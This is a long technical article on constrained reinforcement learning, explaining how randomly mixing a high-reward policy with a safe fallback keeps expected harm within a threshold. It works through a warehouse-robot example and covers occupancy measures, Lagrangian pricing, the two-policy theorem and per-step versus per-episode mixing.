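# Mixing an optimal policy with a safe fallback to satisfy a constraint

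## Policies, constraints and fallbacks

Mixing an optimal policy with a safe fallback keeps an automated decision-maker within a limit on harm while preserving some of the benefit of its best strategy. The agent, such as a robot or a program that bids in auctions, has two complete strategies. One earns the most but does too much harm, and the other stays within the limit but earns less. The agent picks between them at random, with probabilities that bring the average harm to the level its operator allows. The idea comes from the theory of constrained decision processes. Much of the recent work on it is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward.

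### The decision problem

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in some state (where it stands, what it carries, who is nearby) and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. An episode is a run of a fixed number of steps. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its return J(π) is the expected total reward over one episode. The expectation averages over the randomness in the environment and any randomness in the policy.

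A constrained Markov decision process adds a second quantity, one that the operator wants to keep low. Each action in each state now carries an amount of harm as well as a reward. The cost c(π) is the expected total harm over an episode, and the threshold τ is the most the operator allows. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) over all policies π, subject to c(π) ≤ τ.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference for the theory. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count this version among the most popular of the seven they compare. They attribute its popularity to cost and return having the same mathematical form.

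Without a constraint, some optimal policy is always deterministic, and one can find it by working backwards from the last step and picking the best action in each state separately. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) stresses that with a constraint, there may be no deterministic optimum and the backward method can fail. The states now share one allowance, so how much risk is worth taking in one corridor depends on how much of the allowance the other corridors use. Under a single constraint, a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough to reach the optimum.

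### A warehouse robot

A robot carries goods through a warehouse, and each shift is one episode. The operator allows 0.10 expected collisions per shift, or one collision every ten shifts on average. Three policies are ready to run.

| Policy | Return | Expected collisions per shift | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 0.30 | 0.20 above |
| Careful | 90 | 0.12 | 0.02 above |
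| Slow | 60 | 0.05 | 0.05 below |

The fast policy is the *optimised policy*, which has the highest return if we ignore the constraint. Its return is J* = 100 and its cost is c* = 0.30. The slow policy is the *fallback policy*, with J0 = 60 and c0 = 0.05. The *margin* d = τ − c0 = 0.05 is how far the fallback's cost lies below the threshold τ, and the *excess* e = c* − τ = 0.20 is how far the optimised policy's cost lies above it.

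Over a thousand shifts, the allowance is 100 collisions. The fast policy would cause about 300, the careful one about 120 and the slow one about 50. Even the careful policy slightly exceeds the allowance, so only the slow policy may run on its own. It leaves half the allowance unused and earns 40 points less than the fast one.

### Occupancy measures

The effect of mixing on return and cost is easier to see if we describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* rather than its action probabilities. The occupancy measure, q(s, a), is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s during an episode. Suppose the fast policy crosses a blind junction at full speed 20 times a shift, with a collision chance of 0.01 each time, and makes 100 tight turns in the loading bay, with a collision chance of 0.001 each. If it runs no other risks, its cost is 20 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.30.

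The general formula is the same sum. Write r(s, a) for the reward and g(s, a) for the expected harm of taking action a in state s. Then

J(π) = Σ q(s, a) r(s, a) and c(π) = Σ q(s, a) g(s, a),

where each sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Efroni and colleagues give the short proof. The expected total over an episode equals the sum of the expected amounts at each step, however strongly the steps depend on one another. The expected amount at one step is the probability of each state-action pair at that step times the amount that goes with the pair. Adding up the steps gives the formula. The environment fixes r and g, so the policy enters only through q, and q only ever appears multiplied by a constant. Return and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure.

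A policy's expected reward and cost are not linear in its action probabilities, as *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out before switching to occupancy measures. Suppose a robot reaches a crowded aisle only by turning left at two doors in a row, and turns left at each with probability p. It enters the aisle with probability p², so halving p cuts the risk to a quarter. The occupancy measure avoids this problem because its entry for the aisle is already p², and the expected cost is linear in that entry.

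For a table of numbers to be an occupancy measure, the robot must leave each junction only as often as it arrives there, and the shift must start where the problem specifies. These conditions are linear, so the set of possible occupancy measures is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two of them is also the occupancy measure of some policy. In state s, that policy chooses action a with probability q(s, a) divided by the total number of visits to s, where the state includes the time in the shift. The whole constrained problem therefore becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which reliable solvers exist.

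Now let the robot make one random draw at the start of each shift and run the fast policy with probability w, the *mixing weight*, and the slow policy otherwise. Its expected visits are the weighted average of the two sets of visits, and so are its return and cost:

J = w J* + (1 − w) J0 and c = w c* + (1 − w) c0.

As w rises from 0 to 1, the cost rises linearly from 0.05 to 0.30. The margin and the excess together determine the weight at which the cost reaches 0.10.

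### Four kinds of constraint

A limit on expected collisions is one kind of limit among several, and mixing does not suit them all equally well.

A *limit on expected cost* applies to an average that includes the agent's own random draw. When the draw picks the fast policy for a shift, the robot has 0.30 expected collisions, three times the allowance, and the slow shifts make up for it. Such a limit also treats one collision in every tenth shift the same as a pile-up of ten in every hundredth. "Hard constraint" can be a misleading term here. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) call an algorithm safe if the policy it selects for every episode has an expected cost within the threshold, so crashes remain possible. They contrast this with softer limits on the running total over many episodes, under which a cautious episode can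 offset a reckless one, and object that avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. The objection is a good one, but it also applies to their own definition, because the expected cost of a single episode averages lucky runs with unlucky ones.

A *limit on the probability of a violation* restricts the share of episodes that include any violation, for instance "at most 10% of shifts may include a collision". The probability of at least one collision can never be larger than the expected number of collisions, so a robot with 0.10 expected collisions per shift has a collision on at most 10% of shifts. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to show that the expected count is a conservative stand-in for the probability. However, a robot can meet the probability limit and still exceed the limit on the expected count. If it has ten collisions on one shift in fifty and none on the others,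 its probability of a collision is only 2%, but its expected count is 0.20, twice the 0.10 allowed.

How well an expected-cost limit replaces a limit δ on the probability of ever leaving the safe region depends on its scaling. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) limits the average probability of being unsafe over the time steps, and notes that meeting this limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient. In an episode of 100 steps with δ = 0.10, an average limit of 0.10 per step allows up to ten expected unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides δ by the number of steps, T + 1. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. This allows at most δ expected unsafe steps in the whole episode, so the probability limit follows.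 The guarantee is exact when later steps count as much as earlier ones. The two limits are still not equivalent, because the expected-cost limit also rules out some policies that satisfy the probability limit.

If the operator draws one policy per shift, the probability of a collision is a weighted average of the two policies' collision probabilities, just as the cost is a weighted average of their costs. Mixing can therefore meet a limit on collision probability directly, provided the operator knows the probability for each policy.

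A *limit that must hold in every state*, such as "never exceed walking pace within two metres of a person", is not satisfied by meeting it on average. If the fast policy has any chance of breaking the rule, so does every mixture that gives it positive weight, though the mixture breaks it less often. Some limits on totals must also hold every time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below the charge in its battery until it reaches a charging station. Keeping average use below that charge is not enough, because the car could still run out on some trips. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn such a total into a rule for each step. When costs cannot be negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when no step uses more than what remains. They also note that stricter constraints of this sort usually lower the reward.

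A constraint can also require *equality between groups*. For example, a lender may have to approve applicants from two groups at the same rate. A gap in either direction violates this constraint, so caution alone does not satisfy it. Efroni and colleagues remark that fairness constraints can sometimes be written as a constrained Markov decision process.

### Where a fallback comes from, and what the operator must know about it

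The fallback is often the policy that was in use before. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that starts from a safe policy inherited from an earlier deployment, or from a statistical model of actions already known to be safe. In the warehouse, this would be last year's route planner, with its collision log. A field may also have a default, such as a standard dose or a site speed limit. A default can also set the threshold. In conservative exploration, the agent must do at least about as well as the default while it learns, which Efroni and colleagues treat as a special case of the constrained problem.

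The third source is inaction, which is a fallback only where the world stays safe without the agent. Stradi and colleagues defend their assumption of a known safe policy by arguing that real applications commonly offer a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Their own examples only partly support this. A bidding agent that must not exhaust its budget can decline to bid, and a recommender that must not offend can show nothing, but a vehicle that does nothing at speed will crash.

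*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) requires the agent to have a fallback policy it can run and an upper bound on that policy's expected cost that is strictly below the threshold. Earlier work by Stradi and colleagues assumed that the agent knew the cost exactly. An upper bound is easier to obtain, and the usable margin is the gap between that bound and the threshold. If the threshold is 0.10 and the operator can establish from the log only that the slow policy's cost is at most 0.08, the usable margin is 0.02, even though the true cost is 0.05. With several constraints, the usable margin is the smallest of the individual margins. The fallback's return affects the mixture's return but not its safety.

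The fallback must cost strictly less than the threshold, because if its cost equals the threshold, adding any share of a costlier policy breaks the limit. An agent that does not yet know its costs needs some assumption of this kind. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bernasconi and co-authors that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can reliably stay within the limit in every episode and also bring its average shortfall in return down to zero over time. This holds even in simple problems where each episode is a single choice.

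The known fallback need not be the safest possible policy. Zuo and Stradi distinguish its margin d from the *Slater margin* ρ, the largest margin that any policy in the problem can reach. If some gentler route plan had a cost of 0.01, ρ would be at least 0.09, but an operator who had never found that plan could still use only the known fallback's margin of 0.05.

Old cost figures may no longer apply if the environment has changed. Prinster and colleagues note in a footnote that their reasoning assumes a stationary environment, one that responds to actions as it did when the safe policy gathered its data. A change in where episodes begin can also matter. In the linear program in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the distribution of initial states is part of the balance conditions on visits, so changing it can change a policy's occupancy measure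 and therefore its cost. If the warehouse moves the robot's charging dock next to the staff entrance, the slow policy stays the same, but its figure of 0.05 comes from the old layout and may no longer hold.

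## The exact mixing weight and the return it costs

When the operator knows what both policies cost, one equation settles the mixing weight. Setting the mixture's cost, w c* + (1 − w) c0, equal to the threshold τ and rearranging gives

w e = (1 − w) d, and therefore w = d/(d + e).

The left side of the first equation is how far fast shifts exceed the cost threshold, and the right side is how far slow shifts stay under it, each multiplied by its share of the mixture. A fast shift exceeds the threshold by 0.20 and a slow one stays 0.05 under it, so four slow shifts offset one fast shift. The weight on fast shifts is therefore 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The mixture's cost is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10, exactly the threshold, and its return is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68.

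Compared with running the optimised policy all the time, the mixture loses

J* − J = (1 − w)(J* − J0) = (J* − J0) · e/(d + e),

which is 40 × 0.8 = 32 points for the robot. Compared with running the slow policy all the time, it gains only 8.

The best weight for these two policies is w = 0.2. The fast policy has both the higher return and the higher cost, so raising w would break the limit and lowering it would reduce the return. If the optimised policy already satisfies the constraint, w is 1.

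A larger margin allows a larger weight, but the safest fallback isn't always the best one. Suppose the operator finds a gentler route plan with a cost of 0.01. If it also earns 60, the weight rises to 0.09/0.29, or about 0.31, and the mixture returns 72.4. If it earns only 40, the weight is the same but the return drops to 58.6, less than the slow policy earns alone. An operator with several fallbacks can choose between them by calculating the return of each mixture.

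### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, each has its own margin dᵢ and excess eᵢ. Each constraint that the optimised policy breaks limits that policy's weight to at most dᵢ/(dᵢ + eᵢ), and the operator uses the smallest of these limits. Constraints that the policy satisfies don't limit its weight. Zuo and Stradi state the rule in terms of the fallback's weight, which is the largest of the minimums set by the constraints.

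Suppose the operator also allows at most 0.50 damaged parcels per shift on average. The fast policy damages 0.80 and the slow one 0.20, so this constraint alone would permit w = 0.5. The collision limit permits only w = 0.2, so the robot must use that weight, and it then damages 0.32 parcels per shift on average. The fast policy exceeds the damage limit by more than it exceeds the collision limit (0.30 against 0.20), but the permitted weight depends only on the ratio of excess to margin, and the margin for damage is much larger.

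The collision limit binds here because the mixture uses its whole collision allowance, while some of the damage allowance is left over. Usually only one limit binds, because the operator has one number to adjust and both limits would bind only if the two ratios happened to be equal. To use the spare damage allowance without more collisions, the operator needs a third policy, which adds a second number to adjust.

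### What an error in the cost figures does

Now suppose the fast policy's true cost is 0.40, but the operator believes it is 0.30 and keeps w at 0.2. The mixture's cost is then 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12, or about 120 collisions in a thousand shifts instead of the permitted 100. With the correct figure, the weight would be 0.05/0.35 = 1/7 and the return about 65.7, so about 2.3 points of the operator's return of 68 come from exceeding the collision limit.

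In general, if the true costs exceed the operator's figures by ε* for the optimised policy and ε0 for the fallback, the mixture exceeds the threshold by

w ε* + (1 − w) ε0.

An error in the fast policy's estimated cost changes the mixture's cost by a fifth of that error, while an error in the slow policy's changes it by four-fifths. If the slow policy's cost were 0.10 higher than believed, the mixture's cost would be 0.18 rather than 0.10. The fallback usually has the longer record, so its estimate is probably more accurate, but its accuracy also matters more. An operator who has only upper bounds on the costs can use those in the formula and accept a smaller weight on the fast policy.

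It helps to keep separate collision logs for fast and slow shifts. In the example, the combined log shows 120 collisions where the operator expected 100, which is 20% more. The log for the 200 fast shifts shows 80 where the operator expected 60, which is 33% more and points to the policy responsible.

### A better partner for the slow policy

The careful policy can't run alone, but it exceeds the collision limit by only 0.02, so it gets a weight of 0.05/0.07 = 5/7 when mixed with the slow policy. The expected number of collisions is again 0.10, and the return is 5/7 × 90 + 2/7 × 60, or about 81.4. That is about 13.4 points more than the return from mixing in the unconstrained optimum.

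The difference comes from how much return each policy buys with the risk it adds.

| Change of policy | Extra return | Extra collisions per shift | Return per 0.01 extra collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to careful | 30 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| Careful to fast | 10 | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Slow to fast | 40 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

Moving from slow to careful gains more return per unit increase in the constrained quantity than moving from careful to fast. A mixture of fast and slow gains return at the average of those two rates.

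Each policy is a point on a graph of return against cost. Because the occupancy measures form a convex set, these points fill a convex region. Its upper edge is the *frontier*, the highest return available at each cost. The frontier is concave, so each additional unit of cost adds no more return than the one before. If no other route plan lies above the lines from slow to careful and from careful to fast, those two lines are the frontier, and the return at a cost of 0.10 is 81.4. The straight line from slow to fast passes below careful and gives a return of only 68 at the same cost.

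### Putting a price on collisions

The *Lagrangian method* finds the right pair of policies without drawing the frontier. The operator charges the robot a price of λ points per expected collision and looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) − λ c(π).

Each action's score is now its reward minus λ times its expected harm. Because there is no longer a constraint, working backwards from the last step finds the best policy again. When λ is below about 56 points per collision, the fast policy scores highest. The careful policy scores highest between 56 and about 429, and the slow policy does above 429.

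No price by itself produces a cost of 0.10, because the cost drops from 0.12 to 0.05 as the price passes 428.6. At exactly that price, careful and slow both score 38.6 points after the charge, as does every per-shift mixture of them. The operator can therefore choose the mixture that meets the 0.10 threshold exactly, which puts 5/7 of the weight on careful.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, give a short test that proves such a mixture optimal. Let f be a policy whose cost equals τ and which is the best available at some price λ ≥ 0. Let u be any policy within the limit. Because f is the best at that price,

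J(f) − λτ ≥ J(u) − λ c(u), and so J(f) ≥ J(u) + λ(τ − c(u)) ≥ J(u).

The last step assumes only that c(u) ≤ τ. For the robot, no policy earns more than 38.6 after the charge at the critical price, so a policy with a cost of at most 0.10 can earn at most 38.6 + 428.6 × 0.10, or 81.4, before the charge.

### The two-policy theorem

Beutler and Ross show that the robot's case is typical. They study a system that runs indefinitely and maximise its average reward per step, subject to a limit on its average cost per step. A *simple* policy always takes the same action in the same state. They assume a finite number of states, including one that the system can reach from everywhere under every simple policy. They also assume that the best unconstrained policy exceeds the limit and that some simple policy has an average cost below it. Under these conditions, either a simple policy or a random mix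 of two earns the highest average reward of any policy that satisfies the limit, including those that base each action on the whole history.

The proof varies the penalty λ on cost. As λ rises, the cost of the best policy never rises, so there is a critical λ, the lowest at which the cost can fit within the limit. If some λ gives a cost exactly at the limit, no mixing is necessary. Otherwise, approaching the critical λ from below gives a simple policy whose cost is above the limit, and approaching it from above gives one whose cost is below. Both policies are optimal at the critical λ, and a mix of the two meets the limit exactly.

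Beutler and Ross toss the coin again at every step, whereas the robot draws once for a whole shift. They warn in a footnote that when the coin is tossed at every step, the long-run behaviour is not the weighted average of the two policies' behaviour. They prove that a suitable weight exists by showing that the cost changes continuously with the weight, but they don't get a formula like d/(d + e).

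A note added at the proof stage strengthens the theorem: some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. *Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024) explains this geometrically. The occupancy measures form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. One linear constraint cuts through the polytope and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge, so each new corner is a mixture of the two policies at the ends of that edge.

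An optimised policy and a fallback are rarely neighbours in this sense. The fast and slow plans probably differ at almost every junction, so a mixture of them passes through the inside of the solid. The three-policy frontier is also a simplification. A warehouse robot makes thousands of decisions, so its frontier would have far more corners, much closer together.

*Constrained Markov Decision Process and Optimal Policies* (Huang and Zhang, 2012), a student report on Beutler and Ross's proof, describes how to find the two policies in practice. The method starts with any price and finds the best policy for it. It raises the price if that policy costs more than the limit and lowers it if the policy costs less, until the price settles. It then solves the problem at a slightly lower price and a slightly higher one, and chooses the weight that brings the average cost to the limit. Huang and Zhang's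 final line assigns the two weights to the wrong policies. With the robot's numbers, slow would get a weight of 5/7 and the average cost would be 0.07, which is within the limit but gives up return unnecessarily. If the costlier policy should get less than half the weight, the same error pushes the average cost over the limit.

The theorem has two boundary cases. If no simple policy can satisfy the limit, no other policy can either, even one that uses randomness or memory. If the lowest achievable cost exactly equals the limit, there may be no finite Lagrange multiplier that works. Beutler and Ross say it is unclear how to find the best policy in this second case, which is another reason to require a fallback whose cost is strictly below the limit.

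### How many policies several constraints need

With K constraints, there are K Lagrange multipliers, and the best policy may need to mix up to K + 1 deterministic policies. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* extends the Lagrangian approach to costs that add up over a run, as the robot's do over a shift, and gives a linear program that computes the optimal mixture of deterministic policies.

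The number K + 1 again comes from geometry. One constraint cuts the polytope of occupancy measures at its edges, where any point is a mix of at most two corners. Two constraints can cut it at a two-dimensional face, where any point is a mix of at most three. Each further constraint can add one more dimension and one more corner. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove the bound for undiscounted totals in processes that can end by entering a "cemetery" state, even when there are infinitely many states. For discounted rewards, where later steps count for less, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, credit the bound to a 1996 paper by Feinberg and Shwartz, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*.

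Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum add that the policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. An operator with three constraints might need four route plans, but these could be one plan and three successive revisions, each changing the decision in a single state.

Only binding constraints affect how many policies the mixture needs. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) makes this precise: if the binding constraints span r independent directions, r + 1 policies are enough, even when K is much larger. Suppose the careful policy damages 0.40 parcels per shift. Mixing it with the slow policy at the 5/7 weight brings damage to about 0.34, which is within the limit of 0.50. Only the collision limit binds, so two policies are still enough.

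### When the simple mixture is already optimal

Mixing the optimised policy with the fallback gives the best constrained return exactly when the straight line between them lies on the frontier at the threshold. In terms of prices, both policies must be optimal at the same λ. That price can only be the slope of the line,

λ = (J* − J0)/(c* − c0),

which is 40/0.25 = 160 points per collision for the robot.

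The operator can therefore check whether the mixture is optimal by solving just one more unconstrained problem. At a penalty rate of 160, fast and slow both return 52 after the penalty. If no policy returns more, their mixture is optimal by Beutler and Ross's test. Here the careful policy returns 90 − 160 × 0.12 = 70.8, so the mixture is not optimal. The surplus of 18.8 also bounds how much return the mixture loses. By the same inequality as before, no policy within the limit can return more than 70.8 + 160 × 0.10 = 86.8, which is 18.8 above the mixture's 68. The actual loss is 13.4. An operator who finds a surplus of only half a point can keep the mixture and skip the full constrained problem.

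The two rules coincide if each episode offers only a safe option and a rewarding one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) constructs problems close to this to prove how much data any learning algorithm needs. In these problems, one class of policies is safe but earns no reward, and several others earn reward but violate the constraint. The optimum mixes the safe class with the best rewarding one. The rewarding class gets weight d/(d + e), where d is the safe class's margin on the constraint and e is the amount by which the rewarding class exceeds it. Most realistic tasks also have many intermediate options, like the careful policy, which make the two rules differ.

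The simple mixture is still easier to calculate, since it requires only each policy's return and cost and one division. Finding the full constrained optimum requires a model of how every action affects both reward and harm, and an error in that model can lead to choosing a policy that nobody has ever run.

### What a stricter threshold costs

An operator who distrusts the cost figures may aim for τ − Δ instead of τ. A lemma in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses a mixture that nobody needs to run to put an upper limit on the return this gives up.

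Take the best constrained policy and mix in the safest policy of all, the one whose margin is the Slater margin ρ. Give the safest policy a weight of Δ/ρ, where Δ is at most ρ. The mixture's cost is then at most

(1 − Δ/ρ) τ + (Δ/ρ)(τ − ρ) = τ − Δ,

so it satisfies the stricter threshold. Its return is lower than the best constrained policy's by Δ/ρ times the gap between the returns of the two policies. The best policy under the stricter threshold is at least as good as this mixture, so tightening by Δ costs at most a fraction Δ/ρ of the return gap.

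Suppose the slow policy is the safest one available, so that ρ = 0.05, and the operator tightens the limit from 0.10 to 0.09. The fraction is one-fifth and the return gap is 81.4 − 60 = 21.4, so the loss is at most 4.3 points. The actual loss is also 4.3, because the optimum and the safest policy lie on the same straight piece of the frontier. If the limit starts at 0.20 and is tightened by the same 0.01, the lemma gives a bound of 2.3 points, but the actual loss is only 0.6. The frontier is flatter near that limit, while the bound uses the average slope from the safest policy up to the optimum.

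When the agent must also learn, a small margin ρ greatly increases the number of episodes needed to satisfy the constraint strictly. Liu and colleagues distinguish *relaxed feasibility*, which lets the final policy exceed the threshold by a small ε, from *strict feasibility*, which permits no excess. For strict feasibility they tighten the threshold by Δ = ρε/(2H), where H is the number of steps in an episode. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so the return gap is at most H and the tightening lowers the return by at most ε/2. But the error in the cost estimates can't exceed Δ, which shrinks in proportion to ρ. The number of episodes required therefore grows by a factor of H²/ρ², ignoring logarithms and constants. With 100 steps and a margin of 0.05, this factor is four million.

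An algorithm that adds a safety allowance for uncertainty to its cost estimates may wrongly reject the best constrained policy. The proof in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) therefore mixes that policy with a known safe one until the mixture meets the limit even with the allowance added. Let ξ be the safe policy's margin, at least half of which remains after the allowance, and let V be the most by which the best policy can appear to break the limit. The proof can then give the best policy a weight of at most ξ/(ξ + 2V), which is d/(d + e) with d = ξ/2 and e = V. As the agent learns, V shrinks and the weight approaches 1. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) uses a similar mixture for one-step decisions, where the weight on the safe action depends on the situation.

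### Safe on average or safe on every shift

With w = 0.2, one shift in five still runs at 0.30 expected collisions. A worker on the warehouse floor during that shift could fairly object that the safer shifts before and after it don't reduce her risk.

The strength of this objection depends on the kind of harm. Over a thousand shifts, the robot has about 60 collisions on 200 fast shifts and 40 on 800 slow ones. A hypothetical policy that averages 0.10 collisions on every shift would also have about 100 in total. If collisions happen independently of one another, at least one occurs on 9.1% of the mixture's shifts and 9.5% of the steady policy's. Two or more occur on 0.84% of the mixture's shifts and 0.47% of the steady policy's. This difference hardly matters if a collision means a dented shelf. But if a second collision on the same shift is much worse than the first, perhaps because the only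 first-aider is already busy, the mixture is clearly more dangerous.

How often the operator draws also matters. Over ten shifts, the robot runs fast twice on average, but there is a 32% chance that it runs fast three or more times. Three fast shifts and seven slow ones carry 1.25 expected collisions, against an allowance of 1. A fixed rotation of one fast shift and four slow ones removes this variation. For systems that run indefinitely under a single constraint, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that a non-random, round-robin type of policy can also be optimal. But a rotation can concentrate the harm on one crew. If the fast shift always falls on a Friday, the Friday crew bears 60% of the expected collisions, whereas a random draw gives every crew the same risk before the draw.

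At the other extreme, the operator could draw once and keep the result permanently. The sensor-sharing system described above has an optimal policy of this kind, in which a single random choice at the start decides which deterministic policy runs forever. The constraint holds on average over the possible draws, but any one run may follow a policy that always exceeds the limit. A warehouse that drew once a year would have a one-in-five chance of spending the entire year at 0.30.

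Published guarantees often depend on whether the draw counts as part of the policy. Zuo and Stradi count it, and they prove that every randomised policy their algorithm uses during its search for a good policy satisfies the constraints. Their guarantee covers each episode, but only as assessed before the draw. Efroni and colleagues use a stricter measure of violation that adds up only the positive excesses, so cautious episodes don't offset them. Over a thousand shifts, the robot scores zero on this measure if the draw is part of the policy, and 200 × 0.20 = 40 if it is not. The "zero violation" that Liu and colleagues guarantee under strict feasibility also involves a draw, because their algorithm returns an equal mixture of all the policies it used while learning, some of which may individually exceed the threshold.

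A guarantee on the average is enough when harms add up, the operator can repair or compensate for them, and there are many draws to average over, as with scratched parcels, energy use and advertising budgets. The guarantee should hold in each episode, whichever policy is drawn, when the harm is irreversible, when different people bear it in different episodes, or when there will be only a few episodes. For example, a surgical robot shouldn't treat one patient recklessly because it treated the last four carefully.

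Under the stricter promise, every policy in the mixture must satisfy the limit on its own. Only the slow policy does, so the return falls from 81.4 to 60. A compromise is to limit the average cost to 0.10 and also forbid any policy with a cost above, say, 0.15. This rules out the fast policy but permits the mixture of careful and slow, which keeps the return at 81.4. Five shifts in seven would then exceed 0.10, but only by 0.02.

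## Randomising once per episode or at every step

An operator who doesn't want any shift to run fast from start to finish could have the robot draw again at every step, taking the fast policy's action with probability w and the slow policy's otherwise. This is a *step-level mixture*. The weight formula d/(d + e), however, holds for *episode-level mixtures*, in which one draw settles the whole shift. At the same weight, a step-level mixture can have a much higher or lower cost than an episode-level one.

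### Two safe policies with an unsafe mixture

Suppose a robot approaching a pillar steers left or right at each of two steps. It passes the pillar if the two moves match and hits it, incurring a cost of 1, if they differ. Policy A always goes left and policy B always goes right, so each has a cost of 0.

An episode-level mixture also costs 0 at every weight, because the robot goes left twice or right twice. A step-level mixture that follows A with probability w goes left then right with probability w(1 − w), and right then left with the same probability. Its cost is

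2w(1 − w),

which is 0.5 at w = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.10, the weight must be below about 0.053 or above about 0.947. An operator who tests w = 0.02 and w = 0.98 and finds both safe has therefore learned nothing about the weights in between.

Longer episodes make this worse. If the robot must steer ten times and any change of side causes a crash, the smaller of the two weights can be at most about 0.01. At w = 0.5 the robot crashes 99.8% of the time.

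The formula fails because it assumes that the mixture's visits to each state are the average of the two policies' visits. A robot that draws at every step can reach situations that neither policy would reach on its own, such as going right after having gone left. In the warehouse, it might enter a junction at full speed, then draw the slow policy halfway across and stop in front of a forklift.

Step-level mixing can also reduce the cost. If the robot crashes when its two moves match, both policies and every episode-level mixture cost 1, but the step-level mixture costs 0.5 at w = 0.5. *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs* (Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, 2019) gives a more practical example, a queue whose cost increases with both its length and the speed of service. One policy always serves slowly and the other always serves fast. Mixing them at every step produces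 a wide range of intermediate speeds, some of which probably have a low total cost.

Randomising once per episode performs as well on average as randomising at every step when actions don't affect which states come next, as when a lender judges a series of unrelated applicants.

### Turning one draw into a single policy

An operator can keep the cost of an episode-level mixture and still have the robot randomise as it goes. The method is to average the two occupancy measures and divide by the visits to each state, which gives the action probabilities of a single policy. If v*(s) and v0(s) are the expected visits that the optimised policy and the fallback make to state s, the new policy follows the optimised one there with probability

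w(s) = w v*(s) / [w v*(s) + (1 − w) v0(s)].

When the state includes the time, v*(s) and v0(s) are probabilities. By Bayes' rule, w(s) is then the chance that an initial draw picked the optimised policy, given that the robot is now in s. Suppose w = 0.2 and the robot is at a junction at a time when the fast policy puts it there on 90% of shifts and the slow one on 10%. Then w(s) = 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. In a state that only the slow policy reaches, w(s) is 0.

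The new policy makes the same expected visits as the episode-level mixture. Both start in the same place. If their expected visits match at one step, they also take actions with the same frequencies at that step, so their expected visits match at the next step.

At the pillar, both policies start from the same state, so the robot first goes left with probability w. Only policy A reaches the state "has just gone left", so the formula gives A a weight of 1 there, and the robot goes left again. Likewise, a robot that first goes right goes right again, so the cost is 0. This works only if the state records the first move. If it recorded only the time, the formula would give A a weight of w at both steps, and the cost would be 2w(1 − w) again.

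For the warehouse robot, the conversion produces one policy with a cost of exactly 0.10 on every shift. This policy therefore meets even a guarantee that applies to each policy separately, and it has zero violation under Efroni and colleagues' stricter measure.

This may be only a formal gain. At the pillar, the first move determines the rest of the episode, just as the initial draw did. If the fast and slow routes separate at the loading bay and never meet again, one shift in five is still fast from start to finish. Risk evens out within a shift only where the two policies pass through the same states. The conversion also requires knowing how often each policy visits every state, whereas the episode-level formula needs only their total costs.

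### Small weights

A step-level mixture is easier to predict when the weight is small. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, use such mixtures to improve a policy when the agent can only estimate how good each action is. The usual method replaces the current policy with one that takes the action with the highest estimated value in every state, and errors in the estimates can make the new policy worse than the current one. Kakade and Langford's *conservative policy iteration* instead follows the new policy with a small probability w at each step and the current policy otherwise.

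The main quantity in their analysis is the *policy advantage*, A. Imagine that the agent follows the current policy to some state, takes one action from the new policy and then goes back to the current one. A is the average gain from this single departure, over the states that the current policy visits. Kakade and Langford discount the future, so each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and they scale returns to lie between 0 and the largest reward, R. The change in return from mixing is then at least

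[w/(1 − γ)] × [A − 2wγε/(1 − γ(1 − w))],

where ε is the largest expected gain or loss from one such departure in any state. For small w, the gain grows in proportion to w and the penalty in proportion to w². The penalty is necessary because one departure can take the agent into states that the current policy rarely visits, and A says little about how the new policy performs there.

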